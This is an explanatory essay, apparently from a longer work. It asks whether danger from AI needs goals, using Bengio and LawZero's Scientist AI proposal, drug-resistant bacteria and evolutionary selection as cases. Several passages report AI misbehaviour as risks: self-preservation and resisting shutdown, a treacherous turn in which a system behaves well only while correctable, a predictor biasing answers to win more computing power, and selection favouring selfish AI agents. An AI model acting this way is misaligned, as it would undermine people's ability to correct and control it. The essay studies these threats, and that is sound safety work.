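# Does danger need goals? Natural selection, markets and self-fulfilling predictions as counterexamples

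## What "goal", "optimization" and "steering" mean here

Some researchers hope to make powerful artificial intelligence (AI) safer by building systems that only predict and have no aims of their own. One such design is the Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that agency depends on intelligence, on affordances (the actions open to a system, such as displaying a number, sending email or running code) and on a preference for some outcomes over others. They argue that removing any one of these also removes much of the risk. Natural selection looks like a counterexample, because it has no preferences but has produced parasites and drug-resistant infections. Whether such cases count against the argument depends partly on facts and partly on what "goal", "optimization" and "steering"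 mean, since people who write about these cases use the words in different senses.

Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, compares a colony of bacteria that becomes resistant to an antibiotic with a hacker who finds a way into a secure computer system. Both succeed at something difficult, but through processes that have little in common. The antibiotic kills most of the colony, but a few cells happen to carry a mutation that lets them survive, and after enough generations the colony consists of their descendants. No cell ever had a model of the drug. The hacker models the system's defences, predicts what each line of attack would do, and discards most of them without trying them. Only the hacker has foresight, which means choosing an act by modelling its consequences before taking it.

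### Optimization without an optimizer

A definition that covers both cases cannot mention minds or intentions. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without them, as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The definition applies to the whole system, so nobody has to identify the part that does the optimizing. Flint's example is a tree, which grows towards full size from a seed or a stump but does not divide into an engine and the material it works on.

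The smallest worked case is a program that computes the square root of two. It holds a current guess x and repeats one step:

x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

Each step moves the guess slightly downhill on the function (x² − 2)². From a first guess of 1.0, the guess rises to 1.41421… and stays there. If someone overwrites it with 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back down to the same answer. In most programs, tampering with a variable causes a crash or a wrong result. A negative guess, however, goes to −1.41421… instead.

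Many orderly things fail the test. Billiard balls come to rest, but a ball nudged in mid-roll stops somewhere else. A satellite knocked out of its orbit enters a new one. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back water that has leaked out.

An optimization process is any process that reliably moves things from many starting points to a small set of outcomes, whether or not anything represents those outcomes. Four cases show how broad this definition is.

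A ball in a bowl qualifies, because it ends up at the bottom wherever inside the rim it is released, and a push only delays it. But it recovers from very few kinds of disturbance, and a low wall across the bowl would stop it. Flint imagines adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, which would lift the ball over the wall. He concludes that optimization is a matter of degree, and that a system optimizes more strongly if it can recover from more kinds of disturbance and from larger ones. Many people would rather not count the ball at all. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, lists such cases as "boring optimization" because people care about optimization when it is surprising or impressive.

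A thermostat is a somewhat better example than the ball. If you open a window, the heater runs until the room is warm again. If you turn the dial a few degrees, the room settles at a new temperature, whereas you would need a new bowl to change where the ball comes to rest. Flint calls this property retargetability.

A breeding population also qualifies. If many genetically different colonies are exposed to the same drug, resistant strains take over, provided the right mutations arise. If nine tenths of the resistant cells are then destroyed, the rest refill the dish. But resistance to this drug is the target only while the drug is present. If the drug changes, the same process moves the population in a different direction. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Optimization*, counts natural selection as an optimizer with an "implicit preference" for better replicators. "Preference" is a loose term here, since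 neither the bacteria nor their surroundings contain any representation of better replication.

A chess engine passes easily because, against a weaker player, it reaches a won position from a great many starting positions, even though every reply by its opponent is a disturbance. Yudkowsky contrasts Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, with a ball rolling down a rough mountainside. A spectator can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its next move. The local slope indicates where the ball will go next, but the spectator can't assume that it will avoid pits in order to reach the valley.

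Yudkowsky also measures optimization in bits. Given a ranking of the possible outcomes, let p be the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have occurred without optimization. The optimization power is then log₂(1/p) bits, so a one-in-a-million result represents 19.9 bits. The measure needs a ranking and a baseline, and for a process such as natural selection an observer has to supply both. A very improbable result that the first disturbance would undo scores high in bits but fails Flint's test, because it has no basin of attraction.

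"Steering" here combines the two ideas. It means making an outcome much more likely than it would otherwise be, and doing so again after disturbances. In this sense, a thermostat steers the temperature of a room and a drug steers a colony towards resistance. The Scientist AI's designers often use the word in a stronger sense, which requires something that picks outputs for their effects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts honest prediction with giving answers in order to influence what happens, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* labels the same contrast "predicting and steering".

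### Trying things out and thinking ahead

Douglas says the bacteria succeed through selective optimization and the hacker through predictive optimization. Selection means keeping or copying some variants more than others because of how they performed. It shaped the flowers that evolved alongside their pollinators, while a laboratory that edits a crop's genes relies on prediction. Many cases mix the two. A dog breeder has a result in mind but depends on the litters to supply the variants.

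The difference matters for predicting what a system will do next. A predictive optimizer can pursue its aim in new circumstances to the extent that its model of the world is accurate there. Selection fits its products to the circumstances in which it took place, and the fit can fail badly elsewhere. For example, human appetites helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people with those appetites now use contraception and eat too much ice cream. Douglas also warns that selection is easy to underrate because its work is mostly invisible, leaving the surviving variant but no record of the search.

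An older distinction sounds similar but divides the cases differently. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, separates processes that can try many candidates and get feedback on each from processes that get only one attempt. A program that tests millions of settings for a neural network and outputs the best is doing selection. A heat-seeking missile is doing control, because it follows a single path, correcting as it goes, and cannot take back a turn. Control doesn't require foresight, as the thermostat shows, and selection can involve it. Demski classes a chess engine's search through possible moves as selection, because the engine examines many candidates and scores each one, while Douglas classes game-tree search as prediction, because the candidates exist only in a model of the game. Both descriptions are reasonable, but Douglas's distinction is more useful for a question about danger,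 because people outside a process can't notice failures that happen only in its model.

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, fits neither of Douglas's categories neatly. It measures how a network's error would change with each of the network's adjustable numbers, then shifts them all a little in the direction that lowers the error. The square-root program above is gradient descent with a single number. Douglas classes it as selection, but a commenter on the post objects that it has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no competition. The same commenter points to research in which training a language model with evolutionary methods produced different behaviour from gradient descent. Another reader replies that both methods move by small local steps through an enormous space of designs with little or no foresight, and that the possible steps at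 each moment can be thought of as competing. The objection is right about the mechanism, and the reply uses the word "selection" very loosely to answer it. But the reply does establish that gradient descent doesn't look ahead either, so it can produce a system well fitted to a result that no part of the training predicted.

Douglas holds that every predictive optimizer so far, including the human brain, came from a selective one. If so, a process without foresight can produce things that have it. Several commenters ask when selection favours a creature that plans over one with good fixed habits, and one suggests that this happens when surroundings vary too much for fixed habits to cope.

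### Three senses of "goal"

In the strict sense, a goal is something inside a system. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that control behaviour and combine with knowledge about the world. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching prevents it. Psychologists use this flexibility to tell a goal from a habit. They train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. They take it as evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops running to the old spot, and of a habit if it keeps running there. Abel and Ho do not offer these features as necessary and sufficient conditions, and there are borderline cases. Most thermostats store a target temperature and act on it, but they will keep switching on a heater that has failed.

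The unqualified word "goal" is best kept for a preference for some outcomes over others that a system represents and uses to choose what it does. Fornasiere and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. On their account, a chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while an image classifier trained only for accuracy has none. They add that a classifier does have a preference if its designers give one class double weight. Abel and Ho would probably not count this as a preference, since the extra weight skews the classifier's answers without giving it any representation of their effects.

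People also ascribe goals to a system from the outside because doing so helps them predict its behaviour. In one formal version, a system is directed at an outcome to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for that outcome" predicts its behaviour well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test this approach on a mouse that may or may not be after cheese in a maze. If the mouse were replaced with a stone, which cannot move, whatever the stone did would also be the best it could do, so a careless definition would count it as seeking the cheese. Adding a condition about what a system can affect excludes the stone, but it does not settle whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, when each hypothesis predicts the same run through the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective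 measure, and that such scores show only how well a chosen model fits a system.

Experiments on language models show why both kinds of evidence are needed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small grid mazes towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The moves alone don't show whether the model wanted the key or was distracted by it. They therefore trained small decoders on the network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the goal square, along with plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly agreed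 with that map. This is better evidence than behaviour alone that the model represents a goal, though it could know where the goal square is without preferring to be there.

In the loosest sense, a "goal" is a function, meaning the job that something does or the effect that explains why it exists. A bottle cap's function is to keep water in. Petals have the function of attracting insects, because plants whose petals attracted more insects left more descendants. Neither fact implies that the cap or the flower has a goal inside it. LawZero's "minimal" sense of "care" is close to this one. A system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way. By that standard, a thermostat cares about the room, because the warmth it causes determines when it switches the heating off.

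A breeding population therefore has a goal only in the ascribed sense, and its members' traits have functions. A system is goal-free if nothing in it chooses the outputs for the outcomes they produce.

### Four marks of goal-like danger

Dovetail calls agents especially dangerous because, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to bring about the changes they cause. We can ask what trying adds to the danger without first deciding which things have goals. Four features make a danger goal-like, and each is a matter of degree.

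A narrow harmful outcome is one that would hardly ever happen by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harms of this kind, which would take many coordinated errors. A predictor that misjudges risks at random misleads people in every direction, so it is much less likely to cause a particular disaster than one that underrates risk on just the questions that matter for preventing it.

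Flint's definition requires recovery after interference, meaning that the harm comes back after people remove it or push the process off course. Discovery of new means goes beyond recovery. A thermostat recovers from an open window, but only by running the same heater. Flint's robot finds a way over a wall that would have stopped the ball permanently, and bacteria facing a new drug may come to survive it by a mechanism that no earlier strain used.

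The last mark is anticipation of countermeasures, which means acting against a defence before it is in place. The standard example in AI safety is the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while people can still correct it and stops behaving well once they can't. Demski suggests that if something no more deliberate than a thermostat or a plant arose inside an AI system, it might still make that system severely misaligned, though without planned treachery. The hacker can show all four marks. Drug-resistant bacteria show only the first three, because a colony may by luck carry resistance to a drug it has never encountered but does not prepare for one.

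### The four processes

Natural selection spreads the variants that leave more offspring, whatever their effects on anything else. Market competition lets profitable firms grow and drives unprofitable ones out, so profitable practices spread even where nobody chose them for their wider effects. Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, treats both as slow outer loops, in which death and bankruptcy correct the faster learning inside animals and firms. Selection among deployed predictors would be the same kind of loop, in which developers compare whole trained systems and keep or copy some of them. Bengio and colleagues rule it out for the Scientist AI because developers might select systems for what their forecasts caused. A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about what it forecasts. LawZero gives the crude example of a Brazil player who predicts defeat at the World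 Cup and then throws the match. More often, people who hear a forecast act on it until the world settles at a fixed point, where the forecast is accurate.

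## The view that catastrophe requires a goal

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors developed the case for goal-free AI in a series of papers and talks between February 2025 and July 2026. Over that time, they weakened their central claim and made the argument for it more detailed. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) started from the danger that people permanently lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. They think this could happen even if nobody builds a malicious machine, because almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and stop people from interfering. For example, an AI can't finish even a harmless task if someone switches it off.

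Developers would not have to choose the goal, either. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, can give it an aim that only resembles the intended one. A language model trained to imitate human writing also learns to imitate the writers' aims, including self-preservation. LawZero, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), warns that systems trained in these ways can "quietly become goal-directed".

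### The three pillars

Bengio and colleagues call affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence the pillars of agency, building on earlier work by David Krueger and Max Tegmark. All three are matters of degree. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning, which let a system predict the results of its actions. Their example of intelligence without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may understand everything but is almost completely paralysed. Goal-directedness breaks a symmetry, in that a chess engine that prefers winning has taken one of two sides that were equally available. Keeping to that choice requires a lasting record of it, which is one reason the Scientist AI answers each question with no memory of earlier ones.

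A system can have the intelligence and affordances to bring about a result without preferring that result to others. Suppose a system controls the valves of a reservoir and can work out how to fill or empty it. If the system has no preference between a full reservoir and an empty one, nothing in it favours either plan. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that a very intelligent system with vast affordances but no goal has "no reason to use those affordances in any particular direction". They compare it to the laws of physics, which predict that an apple will fall regardless of who is asleep under the tree.

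This is a good argument that such a system would not supply a direction of its own, but its effects could still have one. An avalanche has no goal, yet it always goes downhill. Whether a goal-free AI would be more like the idle valves or the avalanche depends on what surrounds it, including who asks it questions, what they do with the answers and how its developers decide which version to run.

The claim about the pillars became weaker between the two papers. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues said that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they described. They inferred that removing any one would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk, but proposed restricting both goals and affordances as a precaution. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues, including Bengio, claimed only that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the risks. A single clear case of an AI taking control without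 a goal would refute the 2025 claim. The 2026 claim only compares levels of risk, so it could still be true after several such cases if systems with goals were much more dangerous.

### Whose goal?

"Danger needs goals" can mean at least three things. The strongest version is that the AI itself must have a goal. Bengio (2025) came close to this version in a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, when he said that an AI can cause serious harm, other than by mistake, only if it has both the capability and the intention to harm.

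Misuse is an obvious exception, and Bengio and colleagues describe two forms of it. Someone could ask the Scientist AI to help design a biological weapon. Someone could also make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, and adding the result to the next question. The combined system would pursue a goal, although the predictor inside it would still only answer questions.

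A more modest version requires only that some agent has a goal, whether the AI, a user or a developer. Misuse fits this version easily. The harm need not be the goal. Bengio and colleagues point out that people are causing a mass extinction of other species without intending to. If side effects like this count, the modest version is hard to refute with any example that involves people, since people nearly always want something.

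The weakest version of this view is that catastrophe requires at least a goal-like process, meaning one that steers towards the outcome. Natural selection would qualify, so a drug-resistant infection counts against the claim that danger needs an agent, but not against this weaker claim. A counterexample would be a catastrophe that no process steered towards, such as an accident caused by several unrelated faults.

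Bengio and colleagues also include a process without a goal in their account of the danger. They write that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for AI systems that are more autonomous and agentic, and so more dangerous. Here, selection does damage by producing agents that have goals. Their view would face a bigger problem if selection could do similar damage through systems that never acquired goals.

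### The argument from rarity

Bengio and colleagues make the fullest version of the case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in July 2026. They consider a predictor that receives a question and returns a probability. Training pushes it towards a single target, the Bayesian posterior. This is the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a given starting point, called the prior, and a fixed body of data.

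The predictor also serves as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as "dangerous" if, according to the ideal posterior, deploying it even with this guardrail would raise the probability of that harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers.

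The argument begins by restricting itself to harms that require either many coordinated errors or very large ones. One example is a mental-health chatbot that makes healthy users seriously ill through a long series of bad replies. If the guardrail checks every reply, it has to pass harmful ones again and again. With 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, that makes 10,000 false all-clears. If one predictor in a hundred made any particular one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be

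0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. That assumption would be unsafe because one misunderstanding can cause many errors. For example, a predictor that treated flattery as harmless might approve thousands of bad replies. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would conflict with the predictor's answers to related questions, and training penalizes such conflicts.

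Intention is hard to observe directly, but they propose a behavioural signature for it: "reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behavior would reach only with vanishing probability". In his talk, Bengio illustrated the idea with the game of Go. Suppose only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, and a player makes about 100 moves. Someone who moves at random will find a winning line with a probability of about 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Bengio uses the negative logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits, as a score for agency. This score is essentially Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power applied to a player.

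Anyone who keeps winning under these conditions has had some kind of guidance. Practice and search both work by showing which attempts come closer to success. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to ensure that training never gives the predictor this kind of feedback about its effects on the world. Repeated success of this kind is evidence of guidance, but the guidance need not come from a mind, since evolution may produce the same pattern.

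Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are a tiny minority within every narrow band of loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Loss here measures the distance from the ideal posterior. They compare predictors with similar loss because showing that dangerous predictors are rare among randomly initialized neural networks isn't enough. Accurate predictors are rare among those networks too, and training finds them.

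A predictor's errors can be represented as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. The loss roughly fixes the arrow's length but not its direction, and the errors are dangerous only if the arrow points largely along the few dimensions that matter for the harm. The simplest version of the argument treats every direction as equally likely. If, for illustration, 10,000 of a billion questions are critical, then on average one part in 100,000 of the squared error falls on them, and the chance that even 1% does is less than 10^−2,000,000.

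Dangerous predictors may not be this rare in real networks. Bengio and colleagues note that harmful errors could lie along "flat" directions, in which predictors can vary a great deal with little change in loss. Many more of the predictors in a band would then be dangerous.

### Training that ignores consequences

Even if dangerous predictors are rare, training might select for them. Consequence invariance is a rule meant to prevent this. Under it, the loss, the method of updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep must not favor or penalize a predictor because of what its answers cause or are expected to cause.

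The predictor can still learn about consequences. Developers may train it to estimate how many customers would withdraw their savings after a public warning about a bank, but they must not favour a version of the predictor because its warnings kept customers calm. If they later observe the effects of a deployed forecast, they can add the observation to the data for a new training run, provided they treat it like any other record.

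Rewarding a predictor for being right about future events can break the rule. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a system maximizing its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable. Bengio added that it might bias its answers so that engineers would give it more computing power. He wanted to exclude anticipated effects as well as real ones, since a system that can model its influence on the world might learn to exploit that influence even if it has never been deployed.

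Bengio and colleagues also state the rule as a mathematical symmetry. If the prior does not distinguish between certain future outcomes, such as the two sides of a fair coin, training should treat a predictor the same way as a copy with those outcomes' labels swapped. Intuitively, a preference for one of the outcomes would show up as a difference between the two predictors.

They illustrate the symmetry with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a probability of an upward move between ¼ and ¾, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could hold the number near 5 with accurate forecasts, by making upward moves likely below 5 and downward moves likely above it. But a predictor that respects the symmetry has to make mirror-image forecasts on either side of zero, so any pull towards 5 comes with an equal pull towards −5, and it can't hold the number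 near 5 from every starting point.

The protection is only partial. Zero is its own mirror image, so a predictor could steer the number towards zero without breaking this symmetry. The requirement applies to the training process, and a half-trained predictor can violate the symmetry through ordinary errors. Bengio and colleagues say the formal requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the plain-language rule for later work.

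### The bound and what supports it

The pieces come together in a theorem. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band of loss before training starts. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in a band. For example, if at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band at the start, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a billion. In general, the dangerous fraction in each band after training can't exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't exceed it either.

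The theorem does not refer to goals. It classifies a predictor as dangerous based on what deploying it would do, whether the cause is a hidden goal or an unlucky pattern of errors. The 2026 argument therefore depends less on the three pillars than its history suggests. The argument's underlying claim is that a difficult, coordinated harm requires either extraordinary luck or a process that favours the systems producing it. This is close to the weakest version of "danger needs goals", and it makes any source of selection outside the training run especially important.

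Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic, given that a limit C_bad exists. Their argument depends mainly on the two factors being small, and in practice nobody can calculate either of them directly. An adversarial search could refute a proposed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a search that found none would not prove the value right. The paper gives structural reasons for expecting small values, but no measurements.

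The case for a small C_bad is especially indirect. Consequence invariance removes the most obvious reason for training to favour dangerous predictors, but training could still favour some other property that happens to correlate with danger. For example, training might tend to find networks in which small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and dangerous predictors might be unusually common among them. Bengio and colleagues suggest taking predictors with the same loss and testing whether properties visible to the training process can identify stand-ins for dangerous ones. It would be a bad sign if those properties predicted the stand-ins well.

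The argument also depends on the posterior, the target of training, being neutral. Someone who tampered with the prior or the data could bias the posterior, and accurate training would then reproduce that bias. Such a bias should be less likely to arise by accident. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues used a prior that halves a theory's probability for every additional bit needed to describe it. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the outset, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. A theory that describes scheming people does not pose the same problem, because a predictor can use it to forecast what they will do without scheming itself.

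Finally, the guardrail has to work even when the predictor is perfect. The guardrail judges answers one at a time, but many answers that are each acceptable could add up to an unacceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues treat the safety of the whole sequence of answers as a separate assumption, which designers would have to check for each harm and each deployment.

Readers who doubt the limit on C_bad can rely on a simpler result. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the ideal posterior, and deploying it with a guardrail should become as safe as deploying the posterior with one. This result still depends on accurate training and an adequate guardrail. Every real developer stops training at some point, and the result offers little reassurance if they stop early.

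### Outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers only harm that arises from misalignment in the predictor itself. It does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so a predictor could underestimate a new, unstudied disease without violating the argument. It also excludes misuse, inputs designed to mislead the system, and the safety of agents that developers build around the predictor. LawZero describes the predictor as neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either. It may identify that an action breaks a moral principle, but it has no commitment to that principle.

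Bengio and colleagues also state the guarantee for a single predictor, and leave open whether it holds when several interact. Their threshold for danger is an increase in the logarithm of the odds of harm. Suppose the largest increase allowed is 0.1, each of 100 deployed predictors reaches it, and the effects add up. The total increase is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. The effects might not add up this way, since predictors might also correct one another's errors, but certifying each predictor separately would not show which would happen. If developers or customers then kept the predictors whose effects they liked, their choices would also supply the feedback about consequences that consequence invariance keeps out of training.

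Fornasiere and colleagues touch on this problem in a footnote to their 2026 overview. They call the influence of recommendation algorithms on public discourse a cautionary example, and add that rapid changes to a complex, interconnected environment can be catastrophic even when each change looks minor. The footnote appears in a passage about opaque and biased systems, and they don't relate it to the three pillars. Recommendation algorithms are an imperfect example of danger without goals, because companies often tune them to hold users' attention, which means choosing outputs for their effects. The example of rapid environmental changes is harder to reconcile with the view that catastrophe requires a goal. Such changes can be catastrophic together even if none is dangerous alone and no one wants the result, so a test that examined them one at a time could pass them all.

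## The view that natural selection steers and harms without a goal

Natural selection works through small changes of this kind, births and deaths, few of which matter alone. In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which they add up to change in a consistent direction. Individuals must differ from one another, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to inherit whatever made their parents succeed. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote these conditions in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024).

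A dish of bacteria under an antibiotic meets all three conditions. If every cell were equally vulnerable, survival would be a matter of luck. If daughter cells did not inherit resistance, each generation would be as vulnerable as the last. The conditions don't require a goal, DNA or even life. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* gives the mammalian immune system as another example of a Darwinian process, and explores whether one could also occur in neural activity.

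### The arithmetic of resistance

Suppose that a share p of the cells are resistant. On average, a resistant cell leaves w_R descendants in the next generation and a susceptible cell leaves w_S. There will then be p·w_R resistant cells for every (1 − p)·w_S susceptible ones. If the odds are the number of resistant cells divided by the number of susceptible ones, then

new odds = old odds × (w_R / w_S).

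This is the replicator rule for two types, and the ratio w_R / w_S is the relative fitness of the resistant type.

Take a resistant strain that begins at one in a million and leaves twice as many descendants as its rivals. After ten generations, it makes up about a tenth of a percent of the population, and a small sample would probably miss it. After 20 generations, its odds are

0.000001 × 2^20 ≈ 1.05,

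so it is slightly more than half the population. After 30 generations it is 99.9%. This looks like a sudden takeover, but the strain had the same advantage from start to finish. Much smaller advantages have the same result if they last. A strain that leaves only 1% more descendants needs about 1,390 generations to get from one in a million to half, which is about a month if a generation takes half an hour.

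The rule also shows how fast the population recovers from interference. A strain reduced to one in a million returns to about half the population in 20 generations if the drug is still there. Without the drug, resistant cells often leave fewer descendants than the others. If they leave 10% fewer each generation, they take about 130 generations to fall from about half the population to one in a million.

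Bayesian updating has the same form. You revise the odds of a hypothesis by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A hypothesis that starts at a million to one against ends up at about 1.05 to 1 in favor after 20 independent observations that are each twice as probable if it is true. Hypotheses correspond to strains, probabilities to shares of the population, and likelihoods to fitness. Neither process can raise a probability or share that starts at zero, so bacteria need mutation to supply new variants, and a reasoner needs some source of new hypotheses.

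The resemblance matters because the Scientist AI is supposed to approximate a Bayesian posterior. If the arithmetic were enough to make a process dangerous, that design would be unsafe from the start. But a hypothesis's multiplier depends on how well it fits data that are already fixed, and believing the hypothesis does not change the data, while a strain's multiplier depends on its effects in the dish, including any harm it does to its neighbours. Consequence invariance in effect requires a predictor's training to use only multipliers that do not depend on what the predictor causes.

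### What resistance costs

*1990–2021 trend in fatal burden from infections resistant to antibiotics* (Robles Aguilar, 2026) explains two ways that researchers count deaths from drug resistance. Attributable deaths are those that would not have happened if the usual drugs could have treated the resistant infections, while associated deaths are those that would not have happened without the infections. Attributable deaths are the better measure of the harm done by selection, because they are counted by comparing a resistant infection with the same infection without the resistance.

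*Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* gives 1.14 million deaths attributable to antimicrobial resistance and 4.71 million associated with it in 2021, the most recent year in the global estimates. It also gives a forecast of 1.91 million attributable deaths a year by 2050 if policies stay as they are. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the total between now and 2050 at some 39 million, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

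These estimates come from models, and may be too low for the places where resistance is worst. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026) describes a study that followed nearly 10,000 patients with severe infections caught in 41 Asian hospitals. Almost three-quarters of the infections were resistant. Within 28 days, 37.7% of the patients with resistant infections had died, compared with 30.0% of the others. After adjusting for age, underlying illness and other differences, the researchers attributed 19.8% of the deaths to resistance, up from 10.5% in earlier modelling. But in the high-income hospitals, they found little or no difference in mortality between resistant and susceptible infections. Selection made the bacteria harder to kill everywhere, but how many people died as a result depended heavily on the care patients received.

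Doctors, patients and farmers have a goal when they use antibiotics, so resistance does not refute the modest claim that danger needs a goal somewhere. But their goal is to kill the bacteria, and selection moves the population towards bacteria that the drugs can't kill.

Using fewer antibiotics weakens selection for resistance, though perhaps not by enough to solve the problem. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, compared antibiotic use and resistance across 114 countries. They estimate that 10% lower use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths attributable to resistance a year, about 3% of the 2021 total. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence of what a cut in any one country would do, but the estimate gives little reason to expect the harm to fall in proportion to antibiotic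 use.

More than a million deaths a year from antibiotic resistance are enough to refute the claim that danger always needs an agent who wants it. They don't refute Bengio and colleagues, whose argument concerns people permanently losing control to AI. Bacteria have been evolving resistance for as long as doctors have used antibiotics, without people losing control of hospitals, drug companies or governments.

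### Evolutionary suicide

The replicator rule contains only a ratio, so it gives the make-up of a population but not its size. If resistant cells leave 0.8 descendants each and susceptible cells leave 0.4, the odds of resistance double every generation while the population dies out.

In that example the drug causes the decline, whereas in evolutionary suicide the trait that selection favours causes it. The trait spreads because its carriers leave more descendants than other individuals do, but each carrier makes conditions worse for the whole population, until the population can no longer sustain itself.

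Imagine a population of grazing animals in which some individuals are restrained and others are greedy. Let g be the greedy share, and suppose that the numbers of descendants are

restrained: 1 − 0.6g
greedy: 1.2 − 0.6g.

When all the animals are restrained, each leaves one descendant and the population holds steady. A greedy animal born into this population leaves 1.2, so greed spreads. Greedy animals always leave 0.2 more descendants than restrained ones, but the population's average is 1 − 0.4g, where g is the greedy share, so it falls as greed spreads. Once all the animals are greedy, each leaves only 0.6 descendants, and a population of a million will fall below one animal in 28 generations. Selection can't reverse the decline, because a restrained animal born then would leave only 0.4.

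This example leaves out that in most real populations, each survivor has more grass as numbers fall, so the decline may stop at a smaller population. The population goes extinct only if the damage persists when numbers are low, for example because the last animals are too scattered to find mates.

Something similar happens among molecules and programs that copy one another. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) started a simulation with a hand-designed replicator that copied other replicators and occasionally made a mistake. Short parasites appeared almost immediately. Parasites are copied by other replicators but don't do their share of the copying, and short ones had an advantage because they took less time to copy. If parasites crowd out all the replicators that can copy, nothing is left to copy the parasites either.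 Hickinbotham and colleagues note that parasites also appear readily in models and laboratory experiments on early RNA-based life, and would drive those systems to extinction unless compartments or spatial patterns prevented it. Separation helps because parasites can ruin one patch while replicators in another survive and later spread into the empty space.

Selection had produced parasites in software long before that. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes Tierra, a virtual world built by the ecologist Tom Ray, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Shorter and faster programs spread first. Parasites that needed other programs to reproduce appeared next, followed by parasites of those parasites and programs with a form of immunity, a variety Ray had not expected.

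These cases suggest that selection won't necessarily stop short of ruining a population, even though ruin would end the process too. An agent that wanted to survive would have a reason to stop, but selection among individuals depends on which of them leave more copies now, not on what happens to the population later.

Boudry is more optimistic. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), he points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and that predators rarely kill all their prey. This is good evidence that species tend to survive long-established relationships of this kind, but weaker evidence about new ones. Parasites that wiped out their hosts mostly died with them, so biologists today see mainly the pairs that lasted.

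### Selection among AI agents

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes the best-known argument that the same process will shape AI. His two main premises are that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential future AI systems will probably be selfish.

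"Selfish" is used here in a technical sense, for behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. Hendrycks cites an estimate that such killings account for a quarter of cub deaths. A male that cared for every cub would leave fewer of his own, so a gene for this kindness would not last long.

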